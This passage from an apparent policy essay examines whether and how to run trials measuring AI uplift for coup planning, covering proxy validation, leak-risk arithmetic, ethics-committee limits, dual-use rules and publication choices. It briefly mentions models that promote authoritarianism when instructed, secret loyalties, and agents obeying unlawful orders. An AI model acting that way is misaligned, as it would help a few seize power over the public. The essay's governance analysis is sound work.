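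A test's format can also affect its result. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 models for authoritarian attitudes, using questionnaires designed for people, invented scenarios and 1,000 realistic writing requests about politics. A substantial share of the models' answers to the questionnaires were authoritarian, but far fewer of their responses to the writing requests were. A simple authoritarian instruction also made 15 of the 17 models promote authoritarianism more, so testing a model in its ordinary settings may show little about what its owner could make it do.

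### How to check a proxy task

As a proxy, researchers might ask people to plan the evacuation of a ministry instead of its seizure. Both tasks require people to put steps in order, assign roles and prepare for delays. But people planning a seizure also have to hide it from their colleagues and deal with those who have a duty to stop it. If AI doubled people's scores on the evacuation task, we still wouldn't know whether it made them better at planning coups.

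Biology provides some evidence of this problem. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a computer-based study in which AI made 57 novices about four times as accurate. Hong's laboratory trial, which used models from roughly the same period, found no clear effect. The contrast shows how much a conclusion could depend on the choice of task, but it doesn't prove that the computer-based task was a bad proxy, because the tasks and participants differed.

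Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a way to check. They would describe each task by 18 numbers, for example for its complexity, the expertise it needs and how easily others could detect it. From these numbers they would calculate a similarity score, S, for each pair of a proxy and the dangerous task it stands for. They would then measure uplift on both tasks in many such pairs, and see how well one predicts the other. Finally, they would estimate the probability that a proxy with a given similarity score is valid:

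P(valid) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β₀ − β₁S))

In Vaccaro and colleagues' example, designing a way to make a harmless protein stands in for planning how to acquire dangerous biological materials. The similarity score is 0.78 and the probability of validity is 0.88. Both numbers are illustrative, because they made up the task ratings and assumed that β₀ = 0.75 and β₁ = 1.59. With those values, even a proxy with a similarity score of zero would have a 68% chance of being valid, which is not credible.

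The proposal also isn't clear about how well a proxy must predict results on other tasks. The main text requires an R² above 0.25, which means the proxy explains more than a quarter of the variation in those results. The appendix requires only a correlation of 0.25, which explains about 6%. Researchers should adopt the stricter standard before anyone uses a proxy to call a model safe.

This validation would be hard to carry out for coups. The 18 numbers cover six fields of knowledge, including chemistry, programming and social engineering, but not law, politics or military organisation. Researchers could add these fairly easily. The greater difficulty is that the method requires them to measure uplift on the dangerous task, which the proxy was supposed to avoid. They would also need about 200 pairs, each with two uplift studies, to have a 95% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25.

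Vaccaro and colleagues suggest starting with harmless tasks that resemble each other. For instance, researchers could test whether uplift in planning an evacuation predicts uplift in planning a contested company takeover. If it does, that would be a good reason to prefer the evacuation task to an untested proxy. The result would still be weak evidence about a coup, which differs from both tasks in the ways that matter most, such as secrecy and the need to persuade people to break the law.

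### Four premises for a realistic trial

Suppose some researchers consider all this inadequate. They want former officials to plan a takeover of a detailed copy of a real state, with help from a model that does not refuse. To justify this, they would need to defend four premises.

1. The threat is serious.
2. Safer designs cannot answer the question.
3. The answer would change a decision.
4. The researchers can contain the hazard.

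The evidence that the threat is serious is still mostly theoretical. A 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post, *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, argues that Anthropic's Claude Mythos makes some routes to a coup more plausible because a smaller group could now cause targeted disruption. A successful coup can deprive a whole country of its freedom for decades, and governments prepare for other disasters they have never seen. These are reasons to take the threat seriously despite the objection that speculation about future AI would justify almost any dangerous experiment.

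That answer seems to justify studying the threat, though not necessarily this part of it. Someone worried mainly about what Forethought calls singular loyalty might prefer to test whether AI agents obey unlawful orders, which requires no human plotters.

Whether a safer design is adequate depends on the research question. To measure how much AI improves people's planning, researchers need human participants and a believable task. A cybersecurity expert told Paskov and colleagues that if an exercise is unrealistic, "then who cares about the uplift that's given?"

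The realistic trial might not answer the question either. Another expert in the same study explained that researchers have to restrict the possible routes to misuse in order to study anything, so finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on the others. Paskov and colleagues agree and worry that policymakers will mistake a result about one route for a result about the whole risk.

One negative result may teach us little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are ten possible routes to a coup, and for each there is an independent 10% chance that AI helps a great deal. The chance that AI helps a great deal on at least one route is then 65%. If a perfect trial finds no uplift on one of them, that chance falls only to 61%.

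A positive result would be more useful than a negative one, because one route with a large uplift is enough to show a problem. The case for a realistic trial is therefore stronger when safer studies have shown some sign of uplift but left real doubt. Even then, Paskov and colleagues advise policymakers to rely on several studies with different designs. That is good scientific advice, but here every extra realistic trial would add to the hazard.

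In other fields, uplift measurements can inform real decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that defines critical thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses one if it gives certain users "material uplift" beyond what public sources offer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* compares the results of a large trial with a threshold. In the trial, 527 teams played attackers and 67 experts took part in a blinded evaluation. Uplift was below the threshold overall, but slightly above it for radiological weapons.

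A coup trial might have less influence, because many of the proposed safeguards are worth having at any uplift ratio. A company should audit its models for secret loyalties whether the ratio is 1.2 or 3. Evidence might matter more for expensive safeguards. If buying military AI from several suppliers costs a government more, its finance ministry will want a reason to spend the extra money.

The result may also arrive too late, because a rigorous trial can take months or years, and by then companies will have released new models. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that people confuse how well people use AI for a task today with how well they will use it a few years after a model's release. Decisions about release usually depend on that later performance, which a trial run today doesn't measure.

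Before they recruit anyone, the researchers could ask the people who would use the result to write down what they would do if the uplift ratio were 1, 2 or 5. If the answer is always the same, the trial has little value and should not go ahead. The researchers should also agree in advance what result would count as reassuring. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing whether the effect lies within limits set beforehand, because a small trial can easily fail to find a large effect.

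The last premise, containment, looks weaker after the cybersecurity incidents of 2026. Files from a coup experiment would have to stay secret for as long as they were useful, which might be decades for a rubric. Better security also wouldn't stop a sponsor from misusing results it is entitled to read.

Researchers could reduce the hazard by keeping everything on offline computers and deleting each plan as soon as the experts had scored it. But then nobody could check the scores or regrade the plans with a better rubric. Researchers might reasonably accept this loss in a pilot, but it would be much harder to justify in a trial meant to persuade a government to spend money, since critics could dismiss a result that no one could verify.

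### The case for not running such trials

Nobody seems to have published a detailed argument that coup-planning trials in particular should never take place, but the requirements that Emanuel and colleagues set out could support one. A trial has value only if people share the results, and sharing them creates an information hazard. It is valid only if it has enough participants and a realistic task, both of which make it more dangerous. The argument would conclude that no trial can be both safe enough and informative enough to be justified.

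A complete ban would also be simpler to apply, because nobody would have to guess the probability of a leak. Researchers tend to judge their own projects generously, and a committee that assesses each trial separately may approve several that it would have rejected if it had considered them together.

However, making an experiment safer does not always take away much of its value. Defenders can often use a finding without seeing the plan behind it, as in the earlier example of an emergency law with no time limit. Emanuel and colleagues also distinguish a bad method from a bad question, and tell reviewers to consider whether changes could fix a proposal before they reject it.

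A public study is justified only if defenders would learn something useful from it that they could not have learned from a less dangerous one. Supporters can sometimes also argue that governments and companies will run such studies in secret anyway, but this argument is weaker. Even if they do, another set of plans would not necessarily make anyone safer.

The case for banning trials that combine insiders with a copy of a real state seems convincing for now, because researchers have barely tried the safer designs and cannot yet show that those designs fail. The case is less convincing for a trial with students in a fictional country, where both the participants and the plans are less dangerous.

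### A break-even calculation

The decision depends partly on how much the study would reduce the risk of a power grab. Suppose a study raises the chance that a country adopts a safeguard by 5 percentage points, and the safeguard would cut that risk by 10%. On average, the study then cuts the risk by 0.05 × 10% = 0.5%.

Now suppose there is a 2% chance that the plans leak. If a leak would raise the risk by some percentage h, the study raises the risk by 0.02 × h on average. The benefit and the harm are equal when

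h = (0.05 × 10%) / 0.02 = 25%

On these numbers, the study does more good than harm only if a leak would raise the risk by less than 25%.

The result does not depend on the size of the original risk. If power grabs are twice as likely as we thought, the safeguard prevents twice as much harm, but a leak also causes twice as much harm. A more serious threat can therefore justify more expense or more discomfort for participants, but it does not increase the benefit of producing the plans relative to the danger.

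| Change to the example | Break-even increase in risk from a leak |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| The safeguard cuts the risk by 30% instead of 10% | 75% |
| The study raises the chance of adoption by 1 point instead of 5 | 5% |
| The chance of a leak is 10% instead of 2% | 5% |
| Adoption rises by 1 point and the chance of a leak is 10% | 1% |

Researchers could roughly estimate the chance of a leak from the security records of similar organisations, though few such records cover decades. They could ask legislators how a result would affect their votes, but people are often wrong about what would persuade them. Nobody can yet estimate how much a safeguard would reduce the risk of an AI-enabled coup, or how much a leak would increase it, because there have been no such coups to compare.

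These uncertainties multiply, so if each of the three inputs could be three times too high or too low, the break-even point could be anywhere from about 1% to 675%. A committee can't use the calculation to decide whether to approve a trial, and it should be suspicious of a proposal that presents such a figure as a precise justification.

It can still show which assumptions matter. With a 5-point gain in adoption and a 2% chance of a leak, the study is worthwhile only if a leak would do less than 2.5 times as much harm as the safeguard would do good. Former officials may be able to compare the two even if they can't put a number on either. They would also have to consider harms that the example leaves out. A further 1% chance that the sponsor misuses the plans, with the same effect as a leak, lowers the break-even point to about 17%.

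The 5 points must also be an average over all possible results. Suppose a large uplift ratio would raise the chance of adoption by 15 points, while a ratio near 1 would lower it by 5 because legislators would relax. If the two results are equally likely, the average gain is 5 points. But if a ratio near 1 is three times as likely as a large one, the average gain is zero, and the experiment produces dangerous plans with no expected benefit.

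Finally, the example compares the study with doing nothing. If a trial in a fictional country would raise the chance of adoption by 4 points with almost no risk from a leak, the realistic trial adds only 1 point beyond that, and its break-even point falls from 25% to 5%. Researchers can get some idea of this added benefit by running the safer trial first and asking legislators whether a more realistic one would resolve any doubts they still have.

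## What ethics committees can and cannot review

The break-even calculation compared the good a study might do with the harm that leaked plans might cause. An ethics committee at an American university would consider only part of that comparison, because federal rules require it to protect the people in a study and to ignore most of what others might later do with the results. Its approval would be some evidence that the researchers meant to treat participants properly, but almost none that the plans were safe to write.

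### How a committee would review the invented trial

If a US university runs the trial with a federal grant, the Common Rule applies, a set of regulations that many federal departments have adopted for research on people. The committee would first decide whether the trial is research with human subjects. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, and a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information, for instance by interacting with them.

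The committee's protection clearly covers the 120 participants. It may not cover the experts who score the plans, even though they read the most plans, because the researchers want to learn about the plans and not about the experts. It would cover them if the researchers also studied why experts disagree.

The researchers might ask for the Common Rule's exemption for "benign behavioral interventions", which are brief, harmless and unlikely to have a lasting effect, such as playing an online game. The exemption also requires that researchers have no reason to expect participants to find the task offensive or embarrassing. They have several reasons to expect this when the task is planning a takeover of a fictional country, even if it resembles a long game. If they hid the purpose of the tasks, they could use the exemption only if participants had agreed in advance to be misled. An exemption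 is easier to justify for interviews about someone's work, and a review board granted one to Paskov and colleagues for their interviews with experts on uplift studies.

The committee would next decide whether the trial involves more than minimal risk, meaning more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily meet in daily life or routine examinations. The chair or one experienced member can approve some kinds of minimal-risk research alone. Two days of planning may upset people no more than a violent film, but a leaked plan could end someone's career, so the full committee should consider the trial. The committee must have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the university. It can refuse permission or demand changes, unlike the Zurich committee, whose advice was not binding.

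To approve the trial, a majority of the members present would have to be satisfied on each of these points.

| Requirement | What the committee might ask |
|---|---|
| Sound design keeps risks to participants low | Could the sessions be shorter, or could a test of AI alone answer the question? |
| The benefits and the importance of the knowledge justify the remaining risks | Is the result worth the distress it may cause? |
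| The researchers choose participants fairly | Would students feel pressure from a professor, or from pay they can't afford to refuse? |
| Participants give informed consent, and the researchers document it | Does the form explain the task and the legal risk? |
| Monitoring protects participants where appropriate | Who will interview people afterwards, and how many bad reactions would end the trial? |
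| The researchers protect privacy and confidential data where appropriate | Who holds the list that links names to plans? |

The privacy requirement protects the people who wrote a plan but does little to reduce the risk that someone will use it. Researchers who delete every name and identifying anecdote may satisfy the committee and still have 40 usable plans on file.

The committee keeps some control after the trial starts. It can send someone to watch a session, and it would normally review the trial again at least once a year. The researchers must promptly report unanticipated problems "involving risks to subjects or others". A stolen plan would probably count as such a problem, so the committee might hear about the danger to outsiders only after a theft.

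Committees also don't always do what the regulations ask. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study of 104 reviews by committees at ten large medical institutions. In that study, the committees asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases, but half of the reviews did not compare risks and benefits. The figures may not hold for social science, but they are a reason to ask what a committee discussed as well as whether it approved the study.

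### The rule on long-range effects

Under the Common Rule (45 CFR 46.111(a)(2)), a committee comparing a study's risks with its benefits may count the importance of the knowledge as a benefit, but it "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as risks within its responsibility. The rule gives effects on public policy as an example, and a coup that drew on the study's findings would almost certainly be another.

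SACHRP, a federal advisory committee, defends this limit in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022). It argues that long-range effects are speculative and often depend on many other events. In its example, researchers study aggression in the younger brothers of juvenile offenders. The ethics committee should ask whether the study would stigmatise the families, because the results could do that directly, but not whether the authorities might later put such families under surveillance.

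The limit also keeps the committee's work manageable. *Bystanders and ethical review of research* argues that almost anyone could count as a bystander to a scientific advance, and that a duty to predict distant effects would burden committees and deter research. Academic freedom is another argument for the limit. PRIM&R's *Taking seriously the downstream risks of research*, from an association of research-ethics professionals, explains that universities have tolerated the risk of misuse so that scientists can ask the questions they want, and have relied on peer review to remove bad science. Peer review offers little protection against a coup plan, because improving the plan makes it more dangerous.

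The main objection is that the rule treats good and bad uses of knowledge differently. Elisa Hurley, PRIM&R's executive director, makes this case in *AI and the “downstream” risks of research* (2022). She points out that committees count the promise of new knowledge in a study's favour but cannot count careless or unscrupulous use of that knowledge against the study. She mentions a 2017 study that claimed an algorithm could recognise people's sexual orientation from their faces. Critics feared what repressive governments might do with such a tool.

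The imbalance is unusually large for the invented trial. Participants would get little from it except their pay, so the case for running it depends on a parliament or a company acting on the result. Such action is also a long-range effect, and often one on public policy. A committee could count a safeguard the trial might inspire as a benefit without weighing the risk that the trial might help someone carry out a coup.

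The rule still lets committees protect some bystanders. SACHRP wants them to consider harm to people outside a study if it is foreseeable, follows directly from the research and exceeds the ordinary risks of life. A report that named a real official as open to bribery would meet this test. If a stranger obtained a plan, recruited some officers and acted on it two years later, the harm would be enormous. But the committee would have to ignore it, because so many decisions would separate it from the trial.

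A participant who used her own plan would be a harder case. SACHRP discusses HIV-prevention trials in which some participants overestimate how well the treatment protects them, take more sexual risks and endanger their partners. Although this harm depends on the participants' own choices, SACHRP thinks a committee may consider it and ask for better counselling. By analogy, a committee could defensibly consider what participants might do with skills they learned in a coup trial. However, SACHRP's advice is not binding, and some people read the regulation more strictly. The political scientist Margaret Levi, quoted in Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed*, says committees are "legally prohibited" from considering downstream consequences.

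### Simulations with no participants

An ethics committee may never review an agent-only simulation, because it has no human subjects. Other research on AI models can involve very few people. For PowerBench, Martorell and colleagues used people mainly to check the requests and label a small sample of answers. The labels were information about the models, so even the labellers were probably not human subjects under the Common Rule's definition. The absence of human subjects matters little for a benchmark that contains no plans, but a researcher could also run a simulated coup a thousand times and keep the most successful plan without needing a committee's approval.

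A simulation can still fall under the rule if it involves real people. If researchers gave their agents the private medical or financial records of named officials, those officials would be human subjects even though nobody had contacted them. Using their speeches and other public records would not make them subjects. If a connected agent wrote to a civil servant and the researchers analysed the reply, the civil servant would probably become a subject too. The rule requires approval before such research begins, so the researchers could not wait for a reply before seeking it.

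If an agent accidentally contacted a bystander and the researchers did not study the reply, no committee would have considered that person. Without classifying AI agents as human subjects, a university could close this gap by asking for a short review of any simulation whose agents can reach real people or whose output could serve as a guide to a real power grab.

### When a sponsor can avoid review

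The Common Rule covers research that a participating federal department conducts, funds or has otherwise chosen to regulate. The United States has no comprehensive regulations to protect participants in research without federal support, according to *Lesson 1*, a training course from the federal Office for Human Research Protections. An AI company that funded and staffed its own experiment simulating a coup would therefore normally need no committee's approval under federal law. The Food and Drug Administration's rules for private trials of new drugs would not apply to a chatbot that gives political advice.

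The company could lose this freedom by taking federal money for the study or by working with a university. *Institutional Review Boards and Social Science Research*, from the American Association of University Professors, gives an older estimate that about 75% of the largest US research institutions had extended review to all their research on people, whoever paid for it. State law can also require review, as in Maryland, which applies the federal standards to privately funded research. Some sponsors volunteer for outside review.

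A US national commission asked Congress to protect participants in all research, public or private, according to Relias Media's *National Bioethics Advisory Commission Recommendations on Research Involving Human Participants*. Congress did not pass a general law to do this.

Government sponsors have another way to avoid review. Under the Common Rule, "authorized operational activities" in support of intelligence, defence or other national security missions do not count as research, and each agency decides which of its activities qualify. A defence department could describe a coup trial as an exercise to test its own security, and the participants would lose the rule's protection whether or not that was accurate. The head of an agency can also waive some requirements for a study if the alternative procedures are consistent with the same ethical principles.

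Both obvious sponsors of a coup trial can therefore avoid the ordinary committee, and outsiders may not find out. Of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with experts, three were unlikely to be published because of commercial or security concerns. Someone may have reviewed these three, but the public cannot check who did or what they asked.

### What dual-use rules cover

Biologists who work with dangerous pathogens face an additional review that does consider misuse. The written US policy for this review has changed twice since 2024. A new policy on dual-use research of concern, the official term for the most worrying kind, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, the White House ordered officials to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.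 The government released the replacement on 28 July 2026, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. A single national body will review proposals that might come close to what is banned. As of early October 2026, the system was unfinished. The national body was due by 18 October, and universities had until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review groups. Until the agencies finish, a May 2025 suspension of funding remains in force.

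None of this applies to an experiment that simulates a coup, because the policy covers only the life sciences. It also barely covers AI, since it does not prohibit purely computational research, even research that designs new biological agents, unless a country or organisation of concern is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government will monitor the combination of AI and biology but has not banned it.

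The policy is still a useful precedent, because it requires reviewers to make the kind of judgement that the Common Rule excludes. They must consider significant negative consequences for society, including for national security, and the definition explicitly mentions information hazards. This was unfamiliar work for the committees that oversee laboratory safety. *Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research* points out that earlier institutional policies had no such criterion.

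European Union guidance is much broader. The European Commission asks applicants for its research funding to consider whether someone could misuse their materials, methods or findings. Its guidance applies to social science and AI, and covers knowledge that could help criminals or terrorists, surveillance technology that could restrict civil liberties, and profiling that could be used against minorities. Applicants may have to appoint an independent ethics adviser or limit what they publish. An experiment that simulates a coup would be a clear case for such measures, but the guidance applies only to applicants for EU funding, so a company can again avoid it by paying for its own study.

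Universities UK, which represents the leaders of British universities, published guidance on security-sensitive research in 2012 and revised it in 2019. The guidance recommends that researchers who study terrorism or extremism register their projects and keep sensitive material on a secure university server, and that the university have someone who can answer questions from the police. It covers social science, and it might have prevented the Nottingham student's arrest. But it was not designed for AI and mainly concerns material that researchers collect, so it would give a committee little help in deciding whether a team should produce new plans at all.

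### Reviews designed to consider society

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review was designed to review effects that ordinary ethics committees leave out. Researchers who apply for certain grants at the university must include a short statement of how their project could harm society or particular groups, and what they will do about it. A panel from several disciplines reads the statement and may ask for changes. The funder does not release the money until the panel has finished its review.

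In 2021, Bernstein, Levi and colleagues described the first year of a panel that reviews the ethics of AI research proposals. The panel reviewed 41 proposals, and its most common concerns included harm to minority groups and dual use. In a survey of researchers who had been through the process, 58% felt it had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to use it again.

These results are encouraging for a new procedure, though researchers who depend on a panel for their funding have a reason to speak well of it. The survey also couldn't measure whether any project did less harm as a result. The procedure's best feature is probably its timing, because a panel that saw the invented trial before the researchers received any money could ask for a less realistic country or a vaguer rubric while these were still easy to change.

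AI conferences review ethics much later. NeurIPS, one of the largest, introduced ethics review in 2020 and asked authors to discuss the wider effects of their work. Since then, reviewers worried about a paper have been able to refer it to additional reviewers who look only at ethics. Their review can improve how authors describe a risk and what they release with a paper. But a coup study would reach the conference only after the participants had taken part and the plans had been written. Authors can also post a paper online before the conference reviews it, and a sponsor that wants secrecy will not submit one.

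A private sponsor could avoid either system if it wanted to. The Stanford approach would be easier to extend, because any funder can make review a condition of a grant. Longview Philanthropy, which already asks applicants to consider misuse, could require an independent panel to check their answers.

### Who should judge a coup plan

An ordinary ethics committee would struggle to judge how dangerous a coup plan is. *Beyond Research Ethics* observes that committees usually rely on what their members already know, which may not include the relevant aspects of a study. A psychologist, a nurse and a retired teacher may be very good at spotting a misleading consent form, but they are unlikely to know whether a particular order would get troops out of their barracks. They might judge a plan by how dramatic it looks, and so approve a dangerous one or reject a harmless one.

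The Common Rule lets a committee invite outside experts, who may advise but not vote. For an experiment that simulates a coup, these could include a constitutional lawyer, a historian of coups and someone who knows what current AI models can do. A former military officer would also be useful, but would need the same screening as the experts who score the plans.

At the time of the first review, no plans exist yet. The committee would receive the scenario, the instructions to participants and perhaps the rubric. The rubric could be as useful to a plotter as a finished plan. The regulations also require committees to keep copies of the proposals they review for at least three years after the research ends, and at a public university someone might request those files under a freedom-of-information law. A detailed rubric attached to the application could therefore be another dangerous document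 to protect.

The researchers should not hide the rubric from the committee, but they could let two outside experts read it on an offline computer. The experts would report how specific it is, whether the fictional country resembles a real one, and how much they think it would add to what a plotter could get elsewhere. They could also read a few plans from the pilot before the main trial begins. If the plans were more useful than expected, the committee could stop the trial with only four teams' work on file.

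The drawback is that most members would be voting on something they had not read. They could not tell whether an expert was being alarmist or had grown used to such material. To limit this, the committee should choose the experts itself, have each report separately, and hear about any disagreement. Members still need to know what participants will experience, so they should all read the instructions and consent form in full. They can judge whether writing the plan would upset someone without reading it.

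### A specialist committee

A country could create one specialist committee for studies that produce plans for power grabs, instead of having every university improvise this arrangement. Its members would gain experience that a university committee could not get from reviewing one such proposal in a decade. They could also consider related studies together.

The new American policy for biology offers a partial model. Each institution that proposes potentially dangerous work must have a review group of at least five experts with no conflicts of interest, and the policy suggests non-disclosure agreements for sensitive material. The group and the researchers write a plan to reduce the risks, and the group checks the plan every year. A national body then makes a recommendation, within 90 days if possible. This body publishes an annual report that leaves out dangerous details, and it must name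 its members. Because researchers might wrongly declare their work harmless, the body may audit up to a quarter of such declarations each year.

The model is less suitable as a guide to who should sit on the committee. The national body includes government officials, and intelligence and law enforcement agencies may contribute information to its reviews. Governments usually want to prevent pathogens from escaping, so their interests are reasonably close to the public's. But heads of state and military officials are among the people most likely to attempt a power grab. A committee that answered to them would tell them which weaknesses researchers had noticed, and could let them veto research into their own powers.

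A similar but milder conflict already occurs in public health. *Institutional review board challenges related to community-based participatory research* argues that a Massachusetts health department committee should have a limited role in reviewing studies whose results might require the department to act, and recommends an independent committee for such cases. Moving the review to a university or a company would not guarantee independence either. The article cites a survey of 893 committee members at academic institutions, in which 36% had had some relationship with industry in the previous year.

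Even an independent committee could suppress legitimate criticism of governments. If a political scientist interviewed soldiers about illegal orders, or a lawyer showed that a president could extend a state of emergency indefinitely, a nervous committee could treat the work as instructions for a coup. Delay alone could do damage, because a study held up for six months might not appear until after the election it was relevant to.

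The harm from wrongly blocking harmless projects depends heavily on how many projects the committee reviews. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 500 research projects a year on political power, two of which would produce dangerous plans, and that the committee wrongly blocks 5% of the harmless projects it reviews. If it reviewed all 500, it would block about 25 harmless projects a year. If it reviewed only ten, including the two dangerous ones, it would block about one harmless project every two and a half years.

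The committee should therefore review a study only if the researchers intend to produce, test or score detailed plans for taking or keeping power illegitimately. This would cover the invented trial and an agent-only simulation of a coup, but not history, interviews or legal criticism. Universities, courts and opposition parties could share the power to appoint members. Researchers should get a decision by a firm deadline, written reasons for any refusal, and a right of appeal to a body that the government does not control.

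The Common Rule's exclusion is worth keeping in part, because it also protects critics of government. Without it, a committee at a state university could block a study of police violence because the findings might lead to unwelcome laws. A narrower exclusion would let committees consider whether someone could use a study's materials to cause serious harm, but not the political effects of its conclusions. Sometimes a single finding will raise both issues, as when a study finds that one constitutional safeguard almost always fails. The committee could then ask the researchers to give less detail about how a plotter would get past the safeguard, but it should not stop them from reporting that the safeguard is weak.

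A specialist committee would also need a way to review private studies. Funders could require its approval, and AI companies could require it before giving outside researchers a model that does not refuse requests. The companies' requirement would be quite effective for the most advanced models, which few people can obtain in that form, but useless for models that anyone can download and modify. Neither requirement would cover a company that tested its own model with its own money. A legislature would have to make review compulsory for such a company, in a law that the company's government customers could not waive.

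## What to publish, to whom and when

A committee approves a trial before anyone knows what it will find, so someone must decide later who may see the results. There are options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on biology that someone could misuse, considered these options for dangerous influenza research. Its *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) lists three things that researchers can change: the content of a publication, its timing, and who receives it.

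The table applies this to the invented trial, from the most open choice to the least.

| Choice | What outsiders can check | What a plotter gains |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | The statistics, and whether the plans deserved their scores | The plans, the rubric and the reasoning behind both |
| A redacted paper | The design and the statistics, but not the missing parts | General lessons, and a hint about what the researchers thought dangerous |
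| Summary scores | Whether the arithmetic is right | Some idea of whether AI is worth using |
| Staged release | A little more at each stage | The same material later, unless the researchers stop |
| Confidential sharing | Nothing directly, so they must trust the chosen readers | Nothing, unless a reader leaks it or is a plotter |
| Nothing | Nothing, and perhaps not even that the trial took place | Nothing, unless he is the sponsor or steals the files |

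Researchers can combine partial publication, restricted access and delay. For example, they might publish the scores, show the rubric to a few people and delay the rest for a year. Two well-documented disputes, over influenza research and a language model, show what can go wrong.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each found mutations that let H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) calls the work important because nobody had known whether the virus could adapt in this way. But the board feared that the details would let other people make such a virus. For the first time, it advised journals to publish a study's conclusions without such details.

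The advice was not binding, but both journals held the papers back, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. The editors would consider leaving out the data only if influenza researchers and health officials could get it some other way. The government started looking for a secure way to share the data, but when the board met again in March 2012, officials said they had not found one.

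By then the scientists had revised their papers, and Fouchier's group had clarified that its virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the nose or windpipe. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some corrections. The majority thought that the papers would not let anyone cause harm in the near term and could help health officials watch for dangerous mutations, and that censorship would damage international cooperation. The minority thought that Fouchier's paper would help an attacker immediately, and that existing monitoring was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

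Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reported that Kawaoka attributed the board's change of position to a better understanding of the benefits to public health. But CTV News reported that one member said the board would have preferred to keep the redactions, and that export-control law would have made it impossible to share the missing data. If that member was right, the board chose openness partly because the compromise it wanted was unavailable. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

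Some scientists had opposed redaction from the start. One told the science writer Carl Zimmer that the point of a paper is to let others duplicate the findings. This objection is weaker for a coup trial. Virologists need the mutations to repeat an experiment, but researchers could repeat the invented trial with its method and new participants, without the old plans.

Research teams should arrange confidential sharing before the experiment. NSABB said that researchers should deal with misuse early, not when a manuscript is ready. A team running a coup trial could agree in advance who will read the restricted material and where, and check whether any law prevents this.

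The board later named four features that might justify restricting an influenza paper: the research creates a strain that could do substantial harm, the harm could come soon, countermeasures are inadequate, and misuse would take little further information and only expertise and materials that are easy to get. One of them can be decisive. The best plans from a coup trial would probably have the first and the third, since a coup does great harm and institutions are slow to repair. The fourth depends on the reader, because a general already has the troops and a student would still have almost everything to do. NSABB admitted that its 12-to-6 split showed how far such assessments rest on informed but subjective judgement, and a panel on coups should expect to disagree at least as much.

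### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it worried that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It released a version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report, explains that the gaps between releases gave people time to study the risks and benefits as the models grew.

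They did learn something in those months. Four outside research groups studied the full model before its release. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people rated the credibility of text from the three largest versions at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. The small difference between the last two scores made OpenAI more comfortable releasing the largest version. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

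We can't tell whether OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 prevented any misuse, because nobody knows what would have happened if the company had released everything in February. OpenAI also had limited control over the timing, since by August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, one independent researcher announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking to the company and others. Many machine-learning researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and making its work harder to verify, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt.

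Staged release suits a language model better than a coup study. People could learn about a large model by watching what happened after a smaller, weaker version was released, but a coup plan has no smaller version. Researchers could instead release more detail at each stage, but they would learn little from waiting. Spam is common enough that a rise might show up within months, whereas coups are so rare that six months without one after the first stage would be almost no evidence that the second was safe. The main reason to delay part of a coup study is to give someone time to fix a weakness it describes.

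### Whom to tell about a weakness

Security researchers provide that time through a routine called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program reports it privately to the vendor and sets a date for publication. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days. The vendor writes a patch, users install it, and the researcher publishes the details. If the vendor does nothing, the researcher usually publishes anyway, which gives vendors a reason to hurry. When a flaw affects many companies, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact them all.

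This would work almost unchanged for a weakness in an AI model. If the model in a trial readily drafted unlawful orders, the researchers could tell its developer and agree on a publication date.

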